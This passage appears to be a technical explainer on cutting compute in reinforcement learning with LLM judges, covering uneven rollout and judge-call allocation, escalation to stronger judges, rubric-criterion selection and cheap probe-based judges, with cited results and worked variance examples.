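The calculations so far treat all prompts alike, but Nguyen and colleagues predict how often the policy will solve each prompt and divide the rollouts accordingly. For RLOO with right-or-wrong rewards, they derive a gradient variance proportional to a(1 − a)/(n − 1), where a is the policy's accuracy on the prompt and n is the number of rollouts for that prompt. For a fixed number of rollouts, the total variance across prompts is smallest when n − 1 is proportional to √(a(1 − a)). For two prompts with accuracies of 50% and 5%, the best split of 32 rollouts is about 22 and 10, which lowers the total variance by 13% compared with 16 each. The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses recent results and the similarity between prompts. The method adds about 1% to the training time.

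Tests of the method against equal allocation covered three base models, two algorithms and two budgets. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose in all twelve comparisons. On the 2025 competition it rose in seven, fell in three and did not change in two. The largest gains are uncertain, because chance or tuning evidently accounts for differences of several points. With eight rollouts per prompt, the method raised the RLOO score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 2024 problems from 3.4% to 9.7%. But Dr. GRPO scored 7.9% with equal allocation, although the advantages of the two algorithms differ only by a factor of 8/7.

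Nguyen and colleagues leave noisy rewards to future work, but the formula still applies if a(1 − a) is replaced with the variance of the computed reward. Noise makes the best split more even. If 10% of verdicts flip, for example, the apparent accuracies are 50% and 14%, and the best split becomes about 19 and 13.

Judge calls can also be divided unevenly among responses. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) first scores every response a few times to estimate how noisy its scores are, then gives each further call to the response whose mean score is least certain. Each response ends up with a number of calls roughly proportional to its noise variance. In the paper's experiments, this method needed about half as many calls as the closest practical alternative to reach the same worst-case error.

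The worst case is the wrong target for training, where the total noise Σ σᵢ²/mᵢ matters more. Making mᵢ proportional to σᵢ² gives exactly the same total as an equal split. The total is smallest when mᵢ is proportional to the standard deviation σᵢ. Take the earlier plain and confusing responses, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 1, and 24 calls to divide between them:

| Division of calls | Plain | Confusing | Total noise variance |
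|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12 | 12 | 0.091 |
| Proportional to variance | 2 | 22 | 0.091 |
| Proportional to standard deviation | 6 | 18 | 0.071 |

Using the first scores to decide whether to request more can bias the reward. For example, the code might stop if the first two yes-or-no verdicts agree, and otherwise request two more and average all four. A response that the judge accepts on 90% of calls then gets an average reward of 0.936 instead of 0.9, and a persuasive wrong answer that it accepts on 60% of calls gets 0.624 instead of 0.6. To avoid this, the code can use the first verdicts only to decide how many more to request, and compute the reward from the later ones alone.

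### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Another option is to score most responses with a model that needs little compute and use a strong judge only where that score is uncertain. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a reward model that compares two responses at a time and becomes less certain the further a pair lies from its training data. Their method sends the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On RM-Bench, a test of paired responses, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 88.1%. Sending uncertain pairs to the judge gave higher accuracy than sending the same number of random pairs. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but sending them still gave higher accuracy when total judging time was equal.

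Xu and colleagues trained a policy with RLOO, computing each response's advantage as the average of its differences from the others in its group. Sending up to 18.3% of the pairs to the judge raised the policy's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 25.4% by only about one percentage point at most.

One likely reason is that uncertainty correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.21 and −0.23 on two benchmarks). The reward model therefore still scored responses it was confidently wrong about, as happens with an ensemble whose members share an error. The method also turns each of the judge's preferences into a difference of fixed size, so even a slight preference that might reverse on a second call enters the update at full size.

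### Judging fewer criteria

For open-ended tasks, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have the judge check every criterion separately. Scoring can then use more compute than any other part of training. In the training runs timed in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), judging was always the longest stage of a step.

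When GPT-5.5 judged the same response and criterion three times, only 1.27% of its verdicts differed from the consensus, so repeating verdicts would have wasted compute. All rollouts in a group got the same verdict on between 52% and 81% of the criteria, depending on the dataset and policy. Under an ordinary points total, such criteria don't affect the ranking within a group, so skipping them loses little.

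Yazdani and colleagues choose criteria using item response theory, a method from educational testing that rates each exam question by its difficulty and by how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A small network predicts both ratings from the criterion's text. The code then selects the most informative criteria for the current group and applies them to every rollout, so that no rollout benefits from easier criteria.

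A policy trained with the paper's method on half the criteria satisfied almost the same share of all criteria as one trained with ordinary GRPO on the full rubric, with a difference of at most 0.1 points. Training steps took 23.5% to 28.7% less time on the two datasets that were timed. But the paper's method scored 1.2 points above ordinary GRPO when both used the full rubric, so using half the criteria lost that gain. Choosing half the criteria at random lowered ordinary GRPO's score by 2.3 points. Each condition had one training run.

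A simpler way to save compute is to have the judge check all criteria in a single call. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that this did better than separate calls in only six of sixteen comparisons. On average, the single call did worse by about 0.4 points with a 20-billion-parameter judge and 1.2 points with a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge became more lenient, especially towards criteria near the top of the list. These comparisons kept the number of rollouts fixed. A fairer test would use the saved compute for more rollouts, and the single call might then do better than separate calls.

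### Cheaper judges, and why accuracy is a poor guide

The most striking saving comes from replacing the judge altogether. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the internal activations of a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model. The probe predicts whether GPT-4o would consider a criterion satisfied. It learned from 500 responses that GPT-4o had labelled at a cost of about $2.43. Xie and colleagues then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against several judges and had GPT-4o score the results:

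| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe trained a better policy than the 8B model that wrote out its verdicts, and it used 2.33 hours of judging time instead of 24.98. Because the judge calls ran in parallel, saving more than 22 hours of judging shortened the whole run by only 2 hours 20 minutes, from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes. The cost ratio in the allocation rule can therefore differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or elapsed time.

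The probe that agreed best with GPT-4o trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many rollouts scores close to the maximum, which left little difference within a group for GRPO to learn from. Chance variation between runs may also have contributed. The ranking also depends on GPT-4o, which both labelled the probe's training data and graded the policies, so a policy that exploited GPT-4o's errors would have scored well. People preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 comparisons, but they didn't compare it with the policy trained on written verdicts.

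Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared true-or-false judgments of each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than true-or-false judgments did in all four settings, but training on ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties between responses and fewer groups in which every response got the same reward. Many of the policy gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

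Accuracy over a whole dataset counts every verdict equally, but a group-based update uses only the score differences among responses to the same prompt. A judge can be right about most criteria and still give all eight rollouts in a group the same score. Before choosing a judge, a developer can check how often its scores tie within groups and how well they rank the trusted responses for each prompt. A more direct test is to do a short training run with each candidate judge and have people, or a model that wasn't used to train the judges, grade the results.
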